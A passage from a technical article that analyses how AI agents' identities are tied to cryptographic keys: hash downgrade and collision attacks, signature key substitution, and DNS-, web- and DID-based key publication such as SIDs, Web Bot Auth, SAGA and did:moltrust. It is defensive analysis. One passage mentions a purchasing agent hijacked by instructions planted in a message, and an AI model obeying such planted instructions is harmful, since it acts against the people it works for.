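If the CGA Parameters specify the hash function, an attacker can substitute a weaker one, as Bagnulo and Arkko show. Alice makes her address with a strong hash function and names it in her parameters. An attacker, X, searches for different parameters that specify a weaker function and produce Alice's address under it. A recipient applies the weak function named in X's parameters, finds that the result matches and accepts X as the owner. Alice's address is therefore only as strong as the weakest function that recipients still accept.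 Bagnulo and Arkko call this a downgrade attack, a term they take from Bellovin and Rescorla, who found in *Deploying a New Hash Algorithm* that every protocol they analysed would need changes before it could move to a newer hash.

The choice of hash function therefore has to be part of the address itself, so that X cannot change it without producing a different address. Taking more bits from the hash to record that choice would have weakened every address and broken existing software, and the two bits with a fixed meaning in IPv6 might still be useful for their original purpose. Bagnulo and Arkko instead used the three Sec bits, whose eight possible values now each stand for a combination of hash function and number of zero bits. The registry opened with entries for values 0 to 2, all of which specify SHA-1. Aura's rule for higher values no longer applies automatically, since each needs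 a new standard to define it. With so few values, the IETF might eventually have to reuse an old one, which Bagnulo and Arkko would allow only as a last resort, long after everyone has stopped using it.

The same reasoning applies to any agent identifier that contains a fingerprint. If the sender can choose the hash function in an accompanying document, a strong function in the owner's own document does not protect the owner.

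### Collisions from a broken hash function

Schneier wanted everyone to start moving from SHA-1 to SHA-256 at once, while Hoffman preferred to wait because the known collisions had done no visible damage. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013, but much software kept using it. Researchers computed the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. A plain collision is hard to exploit, though, because the attacker has little control over what the two inputs contain.

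A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous. The attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two names, and then finds endings that make the hashes equal. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Leurent and Peyrin reported the first one for SHA-1. The computation ran for two months on 900 rented graphics cards and cost $75,000. They estimated that a repeat would cost about $45,000, and a plain collision about $11,000.

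In "SHA-1 is a Shambles" (2020), Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin used a SHA-1 collision to attack PGP, an encryption and signature system in which users certify each other's keys. They created two PGP keys, one with the victim's name and the other with the attacker's name and picture, whose identity certificates had the same SHA-1 hash. If a third party certified the attacker's key, the certification was equally valid for the key in the victim's name. The attacker controlled both keys, so they could then sign documents as the victim with a genuine certification. The forged key did not match the fingerprint of any key the victim already had, since that would have required a second preimage.

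GnuPG, the most common PGP program, responded before publication. From version 2.2.18, released in November 2019, it rejected SHA-1 identity certifications made after January of that year. OpenSSL's developers, whose software secures much web traffic, decided that their next version would refuse SHA-1 certificates by default, and OpenSSH added a notice that it would soon disable SHA-1 signatures. Web browsers already rejected SHA-1 certificates. Git, the version control system, identifies every file by its SHA-1 hash, so its developers relied on a library that detects collision attempts while they worked on a replacement. Leurent and Peyrin found that SHA-1 was still used elsewhere, including by 18 percent of top-level Internet domains to sign their records in the domain name system.

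An agent designer can avoid all this by choosing a newer function, since nobody has found collisions in SHA-256.

### Collisions from a short fingerprint

Changing the hash function does not help if the address keeps only a small part of the output. Bagnulo and Arkko hoped that other hash functions would make CGAs suitable for applications that depend on collision resistance. But a CGA keeps 59 bits of the hash with any function, so the owner of an address with Sec = 0 can find two keys that fit it in about 2^29.5 (760 million) attempts. That takes less than a second on the machine assumed earlier. Each increase of Sec by one also multiplies the work of this search by the same factor of 65,536.

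Leurent and Peyrin estimated that renting enough graphics cards for 2^64 hash computations cost less than $100,000 in 2020. The table uses that price to estimate the cost of such searches for several fingerprints, assuming a sound hash function. It leaves out key generation, which would raise the figures, and the faster hardware available since 2020, which would lower them.

| Fingerprint | Owner prepares two keys | Outsider matches an existing address |
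|---|---|---|
| CGA, Sec = 0 | 2^29.5 attempts; under a cent | 2^59 attempts; about $3,000 |
| CGA, Sec = 1 | 2^45.5 attempts; about 30 cents | 2^75 attempts; about $200 million |
| CGA, Sec = 2 | 2^61.5 attempts; about $18,000 | 2^91 attempts; about $13 trillion |
| 64 bits | 2^32 attempts; under a cent | 2^64 attempts; about $100,000 |
| 160 bits | 2^80 attempts; about $6.6 billion | out of reach |
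| 256 bits | out of reach | out of reach |

The 64-bit row would apply to any key fingerprint as short as the identifiers of did:moltrust, a naming scheme for agents. The cost in the 160-bit row depends heavily on the hash function. With SHA-1, whose output is also 160 bits, the owner's cost falls from $6.6 billion to the $11,000 that Leurent and Peyrin estimated.

Using a collision to deny a signature works best when the fingerprint is so short that an outsider could plausibly have matched it too. Suppose the supplier disowns the oak offer by producing a second key that matches the address and blaming a stranger for the first. If the address has Sec = 0, the story is believable, because a stranger could have matched the address for about $3,000, perhaps less than the deposit. If it has Sec = 1, a stranger would have needed some $200 million, whereas the supplier could have prepared both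 keys for 30 cents. The second key is then evidence against the supplier, just as Hoffman and Schneier's pair of contracts is evidence against whoever drafted them.

In two situations, a longer fingerprint still does not settle the matter. A supplier whose hosting company generated its keys can blame the hosting company, and the arithmetic does not show which of them is responsible. A program that releases a payment or applies a penalty based on the address alone will accept either key, with no judge to ask where the second one came from. Writing the whole public key into the contract solves both problems if the program checks it.

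### A second key for an existing signature

A signer can also cast doubt on a signature without a hash collision. The usual definition of a secure signature scheme requires that nobody can forge a signature under the signer's public key, but not that the signature fails under every other public key. In some schemes, somebody who has seen a signature can construct a new key pair under which it is also valid. Blake-Wilson and Menezes described this technique, called signature key substitution, in 1999, and Menezes and Smart generalized it in 2004. Pornin and Stern (2005), in *Digital Signatures Do Not Guarantee Exclusive Ownership*, named the missing property exclusive ownership and showed that RSA and the US government's Digital Signature Standard of the time lacked it.

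Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues web certificates automatically, asks applicants to prove control of a website by placing a signed challenge on it. In 2015 Andrew Ayer showed that this gap let an attacker exploit an early version of the protocol. The attacker could take a challenge that the real owner had left in place, construct a new RSA key that accepted its signature, and get a certificate for the owner's site. Meyer, Struck and Weishäupl opened their 2025 conference talk, *Exclusive Ownership of Fiat–Shamir Signatures*, with this case before discussing whether newer schemes prevent this kind of key substitution.

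Disputes over authorship need the strictest version of exclusive ownership, because the signer may be the dishonest party. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021) define it as a game in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*. The attacker chooses everything and wins by presenting one signature that is valid under two different public keys, whether the messages are the same or different. Cremers and colleagues note that this covers a malicious signer who wants to create ambiguity about which key was used. In a companion game, the attacker wins by presenting one signature that is valid for two different messages under the same key. If no attacker can win this second game in practice, the signatures are message-bound.

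Signature schemes differ a good deal on these properties:

- The version of Ed25519 in the widely used LibSodium library has both. Some other versions of Ed25519 accept certain weak keys, which allow one signature to fit several messages.
- DSA and its elliptic-curve successor ECDSA do not have message-bound signatures.
- Among the schemes designed to resist quantum computers, Dilithium, which NIST has since standardized as ML-DSA, and Picnic have both properties. FALCON has message-bound signatures but not exclusive ownership, and for SPHINCS+ Cremers and colleagues found no proof of exclusive ownership.

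Those verdicts apply to the versions submitted to NIST's competition by 2021. NIST has since listed the properties as desirable in its call for further signature schemes.

The published remedy is to sign the public key along with the message. Menezes and Smart proposed this in 2004, and Pornin and Stern described three constructions, one of which has the signer hash the message together with its own public key and sign the result. Cremers and colleagues point out that this can still fail when a key is so weak that it accepts any signature. In their version, the signer also attaches the hash to the signature. The verifier recomputes the hash from the message and the public key it is using, and rejects the signature if the hashes differ. A different key or message gives a different hash unless someone finds a collision in the full-length hash. This adds one hash to each signature, or 32 bytes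 with SHA-256.

SEND partly applies the same remedy by requiring a device to sign its own address. This ties a message to the address, but if two keys match that address, it does not tie the message to either key. An agent that signs contracts should include its whole public key, or a full-length hash of it, in what it signs.

### What claims of non-repudiation assume

Several works published in 2026 claim that agents' signatures will be undeniable, or describe what that would require. These claims depend on assumptions about hash length, who holds the private key, and which records survive.

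*Who is the 'I' in AI?* is the most explicit about hash length. It assumes that SHA-256 is collision-resistant and that a collision-resistant function derives each agent's identifier from its public key, but it doesn't state the identifier's length. Its examples use did:ethr identifiers, which contain a 160-bit Ethereum address, so by the table above a collision would cost billions of dollars. That is adequate today, but the margin is much smaller than that of full-length SHA-256. Verifiers also read the agent's public key from a registry on a blockchain, so a second key with the same identifier would be useless unless the registry listed it. None of the paper's theorems concerns repudiation, and the "mathematical non-repudiation" in its security analysis covers only the owner's signed declaration that the agent belongs to it.

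Key custody is a weaker point, because the easiest way to deny a signature is to say that somebody stole the key, a claim that requires no mathematics. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proves its result on impersonation only for attackers who do not have the private key, and it leaves out secure hardware so that the design will work on as many systems as possible. An owner whose agent has lost $50,000 can therefore claim that the key was stolen without disputing any of the paper's theorems.

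*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents in different organisations, is designed to close this gap. The private key stays in a kernel, a protected layer beneath the agent's software that signs for the agent without releasing the key. A chain of certificates links the agent's public key to a publicly known root key. To deny a signature, an agent must then claim that someone broke into the kernel, and investigators can judge that claim by how well the kernel protected the key. This is an improvement against a hijacked agent, but it helps less against a dishonest operator who controls the machine running the kernel, unless secure hardware keeps the key from the operator too.

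*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a separate gateway that checks agents' requests, and acknowledges a drawback of its design. The user and the gateway share one secret key, which is used to compute a short authentication code for each message. This is fast, but the gateway could have produced any of the codes itself, so they prove nothing to an outsider who distrusts the gateway's operator. Signatures with a private key for each user would solve this, but they would require managing those keys and would delay each message longer. Agents that authenticate with a shared API key have the same problem in a cruder form.

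Even with perfect custody, a signature identifies the key but leaves open whose decision it records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the person who asked for a task, the agent that chose the action, the system that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would base liability on the key. It groups agents' actions under units called A-corps, which sign everything they do. Investigators would trace a signature back through the chain of delegations to a master key and the person behind it. The article presents it as an advantage that no one has to decide whether "the same" agent acted each time. A court would still have to decide who bears the loss when a thief has used the master key. If the law places the loss on the registered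 owner, the owner gains nothing by denying the signature, regardless of the hash's length.

Records determine how much a signature proves later. A thief's signature looks identical to the owner's, so it often matters whether the owner reported the theft before or after the disputed deal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* uses a blockchain to establish that order. Large trades also wait for 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, before they go through, and a new entry becomes final after about 20 minutes. In the paper's example, the owner withdraws an agent's authority shortly after it submits a $50,000 trade, in time to stop the trade. An owner who says nothing during the wait has a much weaker case for disputing the trade afterwards.

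*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on China's national system for agent identity, limits its claim to signed interactions. If an agent causes harm outside them, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign records of what its own agents did and keep them in a shared log that reveals any tampering. It adds that a signature proves only that the organisation vouched for the record, not that the action happened. *InterSAGE* makes the stronger claim that a valid signature on a log entry shows that the named agent performed the action. The more cautious reading is right. If a supplier's agent signs an entry reading "forty cubic metres of oak delivered", the buyer can hold the supplier to that statement, but still has to check the yard to know whether the oak is there.

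*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets the most demanding standard, extending a proposal about research data to agents. Somebody must first specify which actions count, such as messages, file changes or tool calls. For each action, the record must fix which agent acted, what it received and produced, and where the action came in the sequence. Nobody, including the agent's operator, may later be able to deny or alter any of this without a verifier detecting it and locating the altered entry. The definition does not specify how to achieve this. A fingerprint in an address could help establish the agent's identity if it is long enough, but it cannot establish what the agent received and produced or the order of its actions. An operator who can leave an order out of the log undetected can also hide it without having to deny the signature.

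## Key fingerprints published under domain names

A cryptographically generated address has room for only 59 bits of fingerprint, and it changes whenever its owner moves to another network. A domain name can hold 63 characters in each part between the dots, and a company can keep its name for decades while its computers move between hosts. Several recent proposals therefore publish agents' keys in the Domain Name System (DNS), the worldwide directory that computers use to find the address behind a name. *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026) puts the fingerprint into the domain name itself.

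Their proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and not a standard. Six researchers from Grenoble and from Huawei's French subsidiary submitted it on 26 June 2026, and it expires on 28 December unless they replace it. *A DNS-Based Framework for Privacy-Preserving Identity* (Duda, 2026), an earlier draft from the same team, suggested this kind of identifier in March for people and connected devices as well as AI agents.

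### From the name to the key

The owner of an agent generates a key pair and computes a self-certifying identifier, or SID, from the public key P:

SID = Context || base32(ripemd160(sha256(P)))

The owner hashes P with SHA-256, then hashes the 256-bit result with RIPEMD-160, which outputs 160 bits. Base32 writes those bits as 32 characters of five bits each, using digits and lower-case letters but leaving out some that people confuse, such as i, l and o. The two bars mean that the owner puts a short code, the Context, in front. The Context records the key's type and size, and is 1 in the draft's examples. In slides for an IETF meeting, Duda and colleagues compare the result to a Bitcoin address.

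The hash in an SID is 160 bits long, so no outsider can find a second key that fits an existing SID. An owner who wanted two keys with the same SID would need about $6.6 billion at the price used earlier. Duda and colleagues could have kept all 256 bits of SHA-256, which would take 52 characters, still fit into one part of a domain name, and put the owner's search out of reach too. The Context also does not record the hash function, although Duda and colleagues want implementers to be able to replace it later. Once two functions are in use, SIDs would be open to the downgrade attack that Bagnulo and Arkko described for CGAs.

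The draft's worked example is an agent called Detect, which looks for malicious links. It appears under openai.com purely as an illustration, since OpenAI identifies its real agents by another method, described below. A caller finds Detect's key in three steps:

1. It asks the DNS for the text record at _agents.openai.com, where the provider lists the SIDs of its agents. The example lists four.
2. It picks 1exq5yqbl6l48pf0fu7juhltjkrbu2rxf and puts it in front of the domain, which gives the name 1exq5yqbl6l48pf0fu7juhltjkrbu2rxf.openai.com.
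3. It asks for the text record at that name. The record repeats the SID and gives the public key, which begins 1caac9c6. It also gives the agent's name, a description, the protocol it uses (MCP), its input and output formats, and a link to further details.

The example's values are made up. The SID contains the letter l three times, which the encoding excludes, so nobody can use the example to test an implementation.

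Ordinary DNS answers carry no signature, so an attacker on the network can give the caller the wrong key by forging an answer or planting a false one in a server that looks up names for many users. DNSSEC, an extension of the DNS, adds signatures. The owner of a domain signs its records, the operator of .com signs a hash of the owner's key, and the operator of the DNS root signs a hash of the key for .com. A caller that knows the root's key can follow this chain down to Detect's record and reject a forgery. The signatures cover the link in the record but not the page it points to. The link in the example starts with http rather than https, so an attacker on the network could still alter the further details on that page.

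The signatures add little traffic. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) puts the extra size at 296 bytes, which brings an agent's signed record to 905 bytes, within the 1,232 that DNS operators recommend for a single packet. Getting domain owners to sign is harder. In *DANE-Anchored Identity*, Ranjbar (2026) recommends DNSSEC for operators who already control and can sign their domain, but considers it reasonable to fetch keys over an encrypted web connection for the many websites that do not sign. DNS-AID, a proposal covered in an overview by Williams (2026), relies on DNSSEC and places each agent under its operator's domain.

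### The missing comparison

Detect's SID is derived from its key, but a caller who has only the SID cannot recover the key and has to fetch it from what Duda and colleagues call the Trustful Mutable Store. This store should run on many machines so that it rarely fails, protect its records against tampering, and let owners change them quickly, because many agents exist only briefly. Duda and colleagues consider blockchains too rigid for this and propose the DNS with DNSSEC or, alternatively, IPFS, a peer-to-peer file storage network.

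They argue that without a reliable link between identifier and key, an attacker could substitute another key and impersonate the agent. That is true of ordinary names, where the caller has to trust whatever the directory returns. With a self-certifying name, the caller can hash the key it receives and compare the result with the SID, as the purchasing agent did with the fingerprint F in the timber example. The caller then needs the store to be available but does not need to trust it.

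The draft includes no step in which the caller compares the fingerprint in the name with the retrieved key. In both of its protocols, the recipient resolves the SIDs to retrieve the keys and then verifies signatures. Duda and colleagues write that security "depends on the trustful binding of the SID and the public key". This is true for a caller that skips the comparison, since the fingerprint then serves only as a random-looking label.

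Suppose the timber supplier publishes its agent under its own domain, and an intruder gets into its DNS hosting account. The intruder leaves the SID in place and changes the key. Many DNS hosts sign records automatically, so the altered record passes DNSSEC validation. A purchasing agent that follows the draft exactly fetches the intruder's key, verifies the intruder's signature with it, and pays the deposit. If it had hashed the key, it would have detected the swap.

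Duda and colleagues may think the comparison too obvious to write down, since the word "self-certifying" implies it. But their security section warns that a stolen DNSSEC key lets an attacker publish fraudulent identity records, and does not mention that callers could detect a swapped key from the name. They also want the store to return an agent's *current* key, and they recommend key rotation, although a new key means a new SID, just as it means a new CGA. If the supplier puts a new key into the record under its old SID, a caller will accept it only by skipping the comparison, and would then accept a thief's key too. The supplier therefore has to publish a new SID to rotate its key, and its customers have to find out which SID replaces the old one.

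The IPFS version comes closer to closing the gap. IPFS names each file by a hash of its contents, so nobody can alter a file without changing its name. A companion system, IPNS, adds names that are derived from a public key and point to the current file. The key's owner signs each pointer and gives it a sequence number and an expiry date, so the owner can update the agent's description without changing its name. Duda and colleagues require callers to validate every pointer with the public key, and recommend checking every file against the hash in its name. A similar requirement for SIDs would fix the DNS version. They also write that the expiry date makes key rotation possible, but this cannot apply to the key that produced the name.

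As with a CGA, the comparison protects only a buyer who already has the SID. If the buyer knows only the supplier's domain, an intruder can add a new agent with a matching SID and key to the list there.

### Two protocols and the threats they stop

The draft also specifies how agents of different companies get permission to work together. The furniture maker is the Client Provider, and its purchasing agent is the Client Agent. The timber firm is the Service Provider, and its sales agent is the Service Agent. The two firms first run the Delegation and Authorization Protocol (DAP) to agree on a Capability, a signed permit for one job. The permit contains the SIDs of both firms and both agents, the authority granted (such as actions, spending limits and dates), and rules against reuse. The agents then run the Identity and Authentication Protocol (IDAP) and present the permit.

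Both protocols use ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a secret number for this one conversation and sends a value computed from it. Each side then computes the same session key from its own secret and the other side's value, and an eavesdropper cannot compute this key. Signatures on the values prevent an attacker in the middle from substituting different ones.

| Step | Threat it stops |
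|---|---|
| DAP: each firm sends its SID and a signed Diffie-Hellman value | A stranger poses as one of the firms or sits between them |
| DAP: the firms negotiate under the session key | Outsiders read or change the terms |
| DAP: both firms sign the Capability | Either firm alters the terms or denies them later |
| DAP: the firms encrypt it for the Service Agent | Someone who intercepts it reads the terms |
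| IDAP: the Client Agent sends the Capability, both agents' SIDs, a Diffie-Hellman value and a one-time number, all signed | A thief who has copied the Capability tries to use it |
| IDAP: the Service Agent verifies the firms' signatures and the limits | The caller invents a permit or exceeds a real one |
| IDAP: the Service Agent replies with its own signed value | An impostor answers in its place |
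| IDAP: both agents derive a new session key | Someone resends old messages, or steals a long-term key and tries to decrypt old conversations |

In IDAP, the session key protects against resent messages better than the signatures do. Each agent signs only values it already has when it sends its message, and the Service Agent's signed reply does not include the Client Agent's one-time number, so an attacker could resend an old reply and its signature would still verify. But the attacker could not read or write any later messages, because the session key depends on both secrets and on a hash of the whole exchange.

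Two choices weaken the protection of the Capability. The firms encrypt it with the Service Agent's long-term key, so anyone who records it and later steals that key can read the terms, although the rest of the conversation stays secret. In the draft's notation, each agent also has one key pair for both signing and encryption, which Aura's standard for CGAs forbids.

The Capability is well designed to guard against later denial. It contains both firms' SIDs, so each firm signs a fingerprint of its own key along with the terms. This resembles the remedy described earlier for a second key that accepts an existing signature, but uses a 160-bit hash instead of a full-length one. The Capability also limits the damage from an agent that obeys instructions planted in a message. A hijacked purchasing agent still authenticates correctly, but the supplier can refuse an order above the agreed limit.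 If the supplier accepts one anyway, its signature on the Capability shows that it knew the limit.

Every signature check in the table comes after a lookup in the store, so a substituted key defeats each one unless the recipient compares the key with the SID.

### The risks that the draft lists

The security section assumes that callers validate DNSSEC correctly and have the genuine root key. It also states that a collision in the hash functions could enable impersonation, which is imprecise because impersonating an existing agent takes a second preimage. A collision would mainly help the provider, which manages its agents' identities and may well generate their keys.

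A thief with an agent's private key can act as the agent and issue false delegations. Duda and colleagues recommend short-lived Capabilities, key rotation and some means of revocation, but specify no mechanism for revoking a key. Deleting the DNS record does not take effect at once, because callers may keep a copy and an attacker on the network can go on supplying the old signed record until its signature expires, often days or weeks later. Raskar and colleagues point out that DNSSEC guarantees that a record is authentic but not that it is current, and consider this a serious problem for agents that change hosts every few seconds. Key theft is a greater concern here than changing hosts, because the SID and key can stay the same when an agent moves.

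The remaining warnings concern availability and privacy. Attackers can overload DNS servers, or trigger so many lookups and signature checks that an agent runs out of capacity. On IPFS, they can withhold files or surround a victim's computer with machines they control. Long chains of delegation take more work to verify, so implementers should limit their length and check for loops. Public records reveal business relationships. A provider that lists all its agents at one fixed name lets competitors see what it runs, so Duda and colleagues advise publishing as little as possible.

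### Identity, trust and recognisable names

Duda and colleagues separate the question of who an agent is from the question of why anyone should believe it and accept its actions. An SID and a key establish only identity. To decide whether to trust an agent, people and organisations need names they recognise, such as travel.booking.com, which means more to them than a string of random characters. An agent does not need its own reputation, because its provider vouches for it and has a domain with a history. An Agent Broker between the firms keeps a searchable index of agents. The purchasing agent trusts its own provider, the provider trusts the broker and the store, and the timber firm vouches for the sales agent.

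The separation is sound, since a known firm's domain gives a buyer some reason to expect decent oak and a fingerprint does not. But Duda and colleagues go on to define trust as a name, an identifier and a public key, and a swindler can have all three. A domain name shows who controls the domain, which may not lead to a legal owner. Raskar and colleagues note that the public records of domain ownership have been mostly redacted since the EU's data protection law took effect, and that owners largely vouch for their own details. Trust also does not automatically pass along a chain. The furniture maker may trust the supplier to deliver wood without trusting its choice of hosting company. Duda and colleagues allow for this by letting one party trust the next "under specific conditions", which each party sets.

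### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by the web address of a key directory, with no fingerprint in the name. It was developed to help websites identify automated visitors. These visitors identify themselves by a line of text that anyone can copy, or by network addresses that many companies share when they rent servers from the same cloud provider. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) propose a protocol in which visitors sign their requests instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. An IETF working group has adopted their draft, most recently updated on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard.

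1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed place on its web domain.
2. The agent signs parts of each request and attaches three extra lines. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers with its start and expiry times and the key's fingerprint, and the address of the operator's domain.
3. The website fetches the file from that domain, or uses a recent copy, picks the key with the matching fingerprint, and verifies the signature.

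The fingerprint, which the draft calls a thumbprint, is a full 256-bit SHA-256 hash. In August 2025, Willison, a software developer, captured a signed request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The request listed chatgpt.com as its source, expired after an hour, and included a thumbprint beginning otMqcjr1. When the ticket seller SeatGeek tested its verification software, the key it retrieved from OpenAI's directory had the same thumbprint.

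A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The address is the identity, so an operator can rotate keys by adding the new key to the file and later removing the old one. If the website cannot reach the directory but already holds the key, it uses the key's thumbprint as the identity instead, so a new key means a new identity, as with an SID.

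Key substitution can happen here even when every thumbprint is correct. Suppose a website keeps all the keys it has fetched in one list, sorted by thumbprint. A fraudster publishes a key on their own domain, and the website adds it to the list. The fraudster then signs a request with that key but gives the timber supplier's domain as the source. The website finds the key, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to the supplier. The supplier cannot detect this because nobody consulted its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the address and the key together.

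A domain owner can also copy someone else's public key into its own directory, and several domains may publish the same key. Copying a key gains little, because the signature on each request covers the address given as its source, so nobody can relabel a request from chatgpt.com as coming from another domain. Meunier and Major recommend signing the directory and its domain's name with each listed key, which shows that the key's holder agreed to the listing.

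The minimum signature is too narrow for orders and payments. It covers only the website's domain and the source address, so anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse the signature for a different page or action until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature covers a message's content only if the agent adds a hash of the content and signs that too. Meunier and Major left the hash optional because most automated visitors only fetch pages. A purchasing agent that sends a bank account number in the content should always include the hash.

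The signature covers the thumbprint, which is a full-length hash of the signer's public key. This makes it much harder to construct a second key that would also validate the signature, provided the verifier recomputes the thumbprint from the key it uses. The draft includes no mechanism for revoking keys. An operator can remove a stolen key from the directory, but websites may still accept it until their copies of the directory expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

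### Web Bot Auth in use

Unlike the SID draft, Web Bot Auth already has large users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page current in late November 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host many websites, verify these signatures automatically.

Google is more cautious. It introduced its Google-Agent in March 2026 and published instructions for verifying signed requests on 4 May, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of the agent's requests carry a signature, under the name agent.bot.goog, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses, reverse DNS and the visitor's text label. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that the security firm DataDome saw signatures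 on a few requests from Meta's Muse agent and its web indexer from about 12 October, with no announcement from Meta.

A website cannot reject unsigned requests as long as most genuine requests are unsigned, so Web Bot Auth has the same gap as CGAs and A2A's self-declared agent cards. Meunier and Major accept this and write that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender.

A signature from chatgpt.com also covers a very large number of people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that servers can see the company that runs the agent but not the person behind it. A website that wants to stop one abusive customer may have to block everyone who uses the same service. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports a remedy, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A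 new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

Cloudflare also requires more than a signature as evidence of good behaviour. Its *Verified bots* lists two conditions for verified status. An operator must identify itself reliably, by a signature or another accepted method, and its agent must behave, for example by obeying a site's rules for automated visitors and keeping its request rate reasonable. Duda and colleagues would call these identity and trust, though they derive trust from the name rather than from conduct.

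### SAGA's registry

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) identifies an agent by its owner's email address followed by a name, such as alice@company.com:calendar_agent, rather than by a key fingerprint. Instead of domain directories, it uses a central service, the Provider, which keeps a register of users and agents. Three signatures tie each agent to its key. A certification authority signs the identifier and key, the owner signs them together with the agent's device and network details, and the Provider signs the whole registration. The owner can rotate the agent's keys without changing its identifier.

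To contact another agent, an agent asks the Provider for that agent's details and a one-time key. The Provider first checks whether that agent's owner permits the contact. The agents then talk directly, using a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. Syros and colleagues built the system and simulated eight kinds of attack. In one, a malicious agent presented a benign agent's signed registration as its own. The recipient checked the signature against the malicious agent's details, and the check failed. With the agents and the Provider on three continents, the protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took about 28 to 365 seconds.

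These tests cover dishonest agents and stolen tokens. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, though it may be curious about what it sees, and that nobody tampers with its registers. If the certification authority were independent, a dishonest Provider could not replace an agent's key on its own, because it would also need false certificates for the owner and the agent. In the prototype, however, the certification authority runs as part of the Provider, so one operator could both replace the key and issue the false certificates.

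### What a dishonest operator could do

DNSSEC and encrypted web connections keep strangers from altering keys on the way to the caller, but the organisations that publish the keys can still change them. The registry that runs .com, for example, signs the hash of each domain owner's key, so it could replace that hash and take over every name under the domain.

| Design | Who could swap the key of an existing agent | What the caller would notice |
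|---|---|---|
| SID draft as written | The domain owner, its DNS host, or the registry above it | Nothing |
| SID draft with the hash comparison | Nobody without a second preimage | The key does not fit the SID |
| Web Bot Auth | The domain owner, its web or DNS host, or the registry | Nothing beyond a new key |
| SAGA | The Provider, with the certification authority's help | Nothing |

The second row assumes that the caller already has the SID. Even then, a dishonest DNS host can delete the agent's record, and a provider that generated the agent's keys can sign as the agent without replacing them. In Web Bot Auth, a key that an attacker adds to the directory looks like an ordinary key rotation. To add one, a DNS host or registry would have to send the domain's visitors to its own server and get a web certificate for the domain. The domain's owner might later discover this in public certificate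 logs, but a website verifying a request has no reason to check them.

A domain owner can deny a signature by removing the key from its directory and claiming that it never published it, which is easier than finding a hash collision. A DNS record with DNSSEC gives the buyer better evidence against this than a web directory does, because the record comes with a dated signature. A buyer that saves the record with the rest of the chain can later show a judge that the domain published that key at the time of the order. An encrypted web connection leaves no such proof, because both ends share the secret that protects it, so the recipient could have written the file itself. Web Bot Auth's optional signature on the directory does not solve this, since it is made with the same key. It shows that the key's holder named the domain, but the domain's owner can still deny having published the key.

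## Key fingerprints inside decentralized identifiers

A supplier that publishes its keys under its own domain must trust its DNS and web hosts not to change them. Decentralized identifiers, or DIDs, are another way to publish keys, and some include a fingerprint that exposes such a change. A DID begins with "did:", followed by the name of a method and a string in the format that method defines. Software that supports the method can turn the DID into a DID document, a file that lists the agent's public keys and the addresses of its services.

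A decentralized identifier need not be derived from a key. In did:web, one of the simplest methods, the identifier contains a domain name and an optional path to the document. The W3C Credentials Community Group's *Web DID Method Specification* requires the domain to have a web certificate, so the identifier is as trustworthy as the website and the people who run it. The methods did:moltrust, did:wba and did:webs each add a key fingerprint to the identifier.

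### Sixty-four bits in did:moltrust

*The did:moltrust DID Method Specification* (Kroehl, 2026), a version 0.2 draft published in April, describes a DID method for AI agents. The Zurich company CryptoKRI operates the method, keeps a registry of agents, and records a hash of each new agent's DID document on Base, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, so that anyone can detect a later change to the original registration.

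To make an identifier, the registry hashes the agent's 32-byte Ed25519 public key with SHA-256, keeps the first 8 bytes of the result and writes them as 16 hexadecimal digits. Kroehl's example uses a public key from the test data in the Ed25519 standard, which begins d75a9801. Its hash begins 21fe31dfa154a261, so the identifier is did:moltrust:21fe31dfa154a261. Unlike the made-up SID for the agent Detect, this example is correct, and developers can test their software against it. (The standard also prints the matching private key, so nobody should trust an agent that uses this identifier.)

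Eight bytes are 64 bits. At the prices used earlier, an outsider would pay about $100,000 to match one particular identifier, and an owner could prepare two keys with the same identifier for less than a cent. With a million agents in the registry, an outsider trying to match any one of them would need 2^44 attempts, or about five hours on the machine assumed earlier.

A stranger whose key matches the supplier's fingerprint can fool only a buyer that hashes the key it has received, compares the 16 digits and never consults the registry. A purchasing agent that asks the registry for the supplier's document gets the key that the supplier registered. A buyer that trusts the registry completely doesn't need the fingerprint. The fingerprint is valuable to buyers who want to do without the registry or check it, and for them 64 bits is short. A dishonest owner with two matching keys is a smaller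 problem, because the dated registration shows which key came first and makes it harder for the owner to deny a signature by producing the second one.

A DID has room for a longer hash, and all 256 bits would take 64 hexadecimal digits. Kroehl doesn't explain why the hash stops at 16 digits, but the likely reason is that the registry's older identifiers were already that long.

### Derived and assigned identifiers

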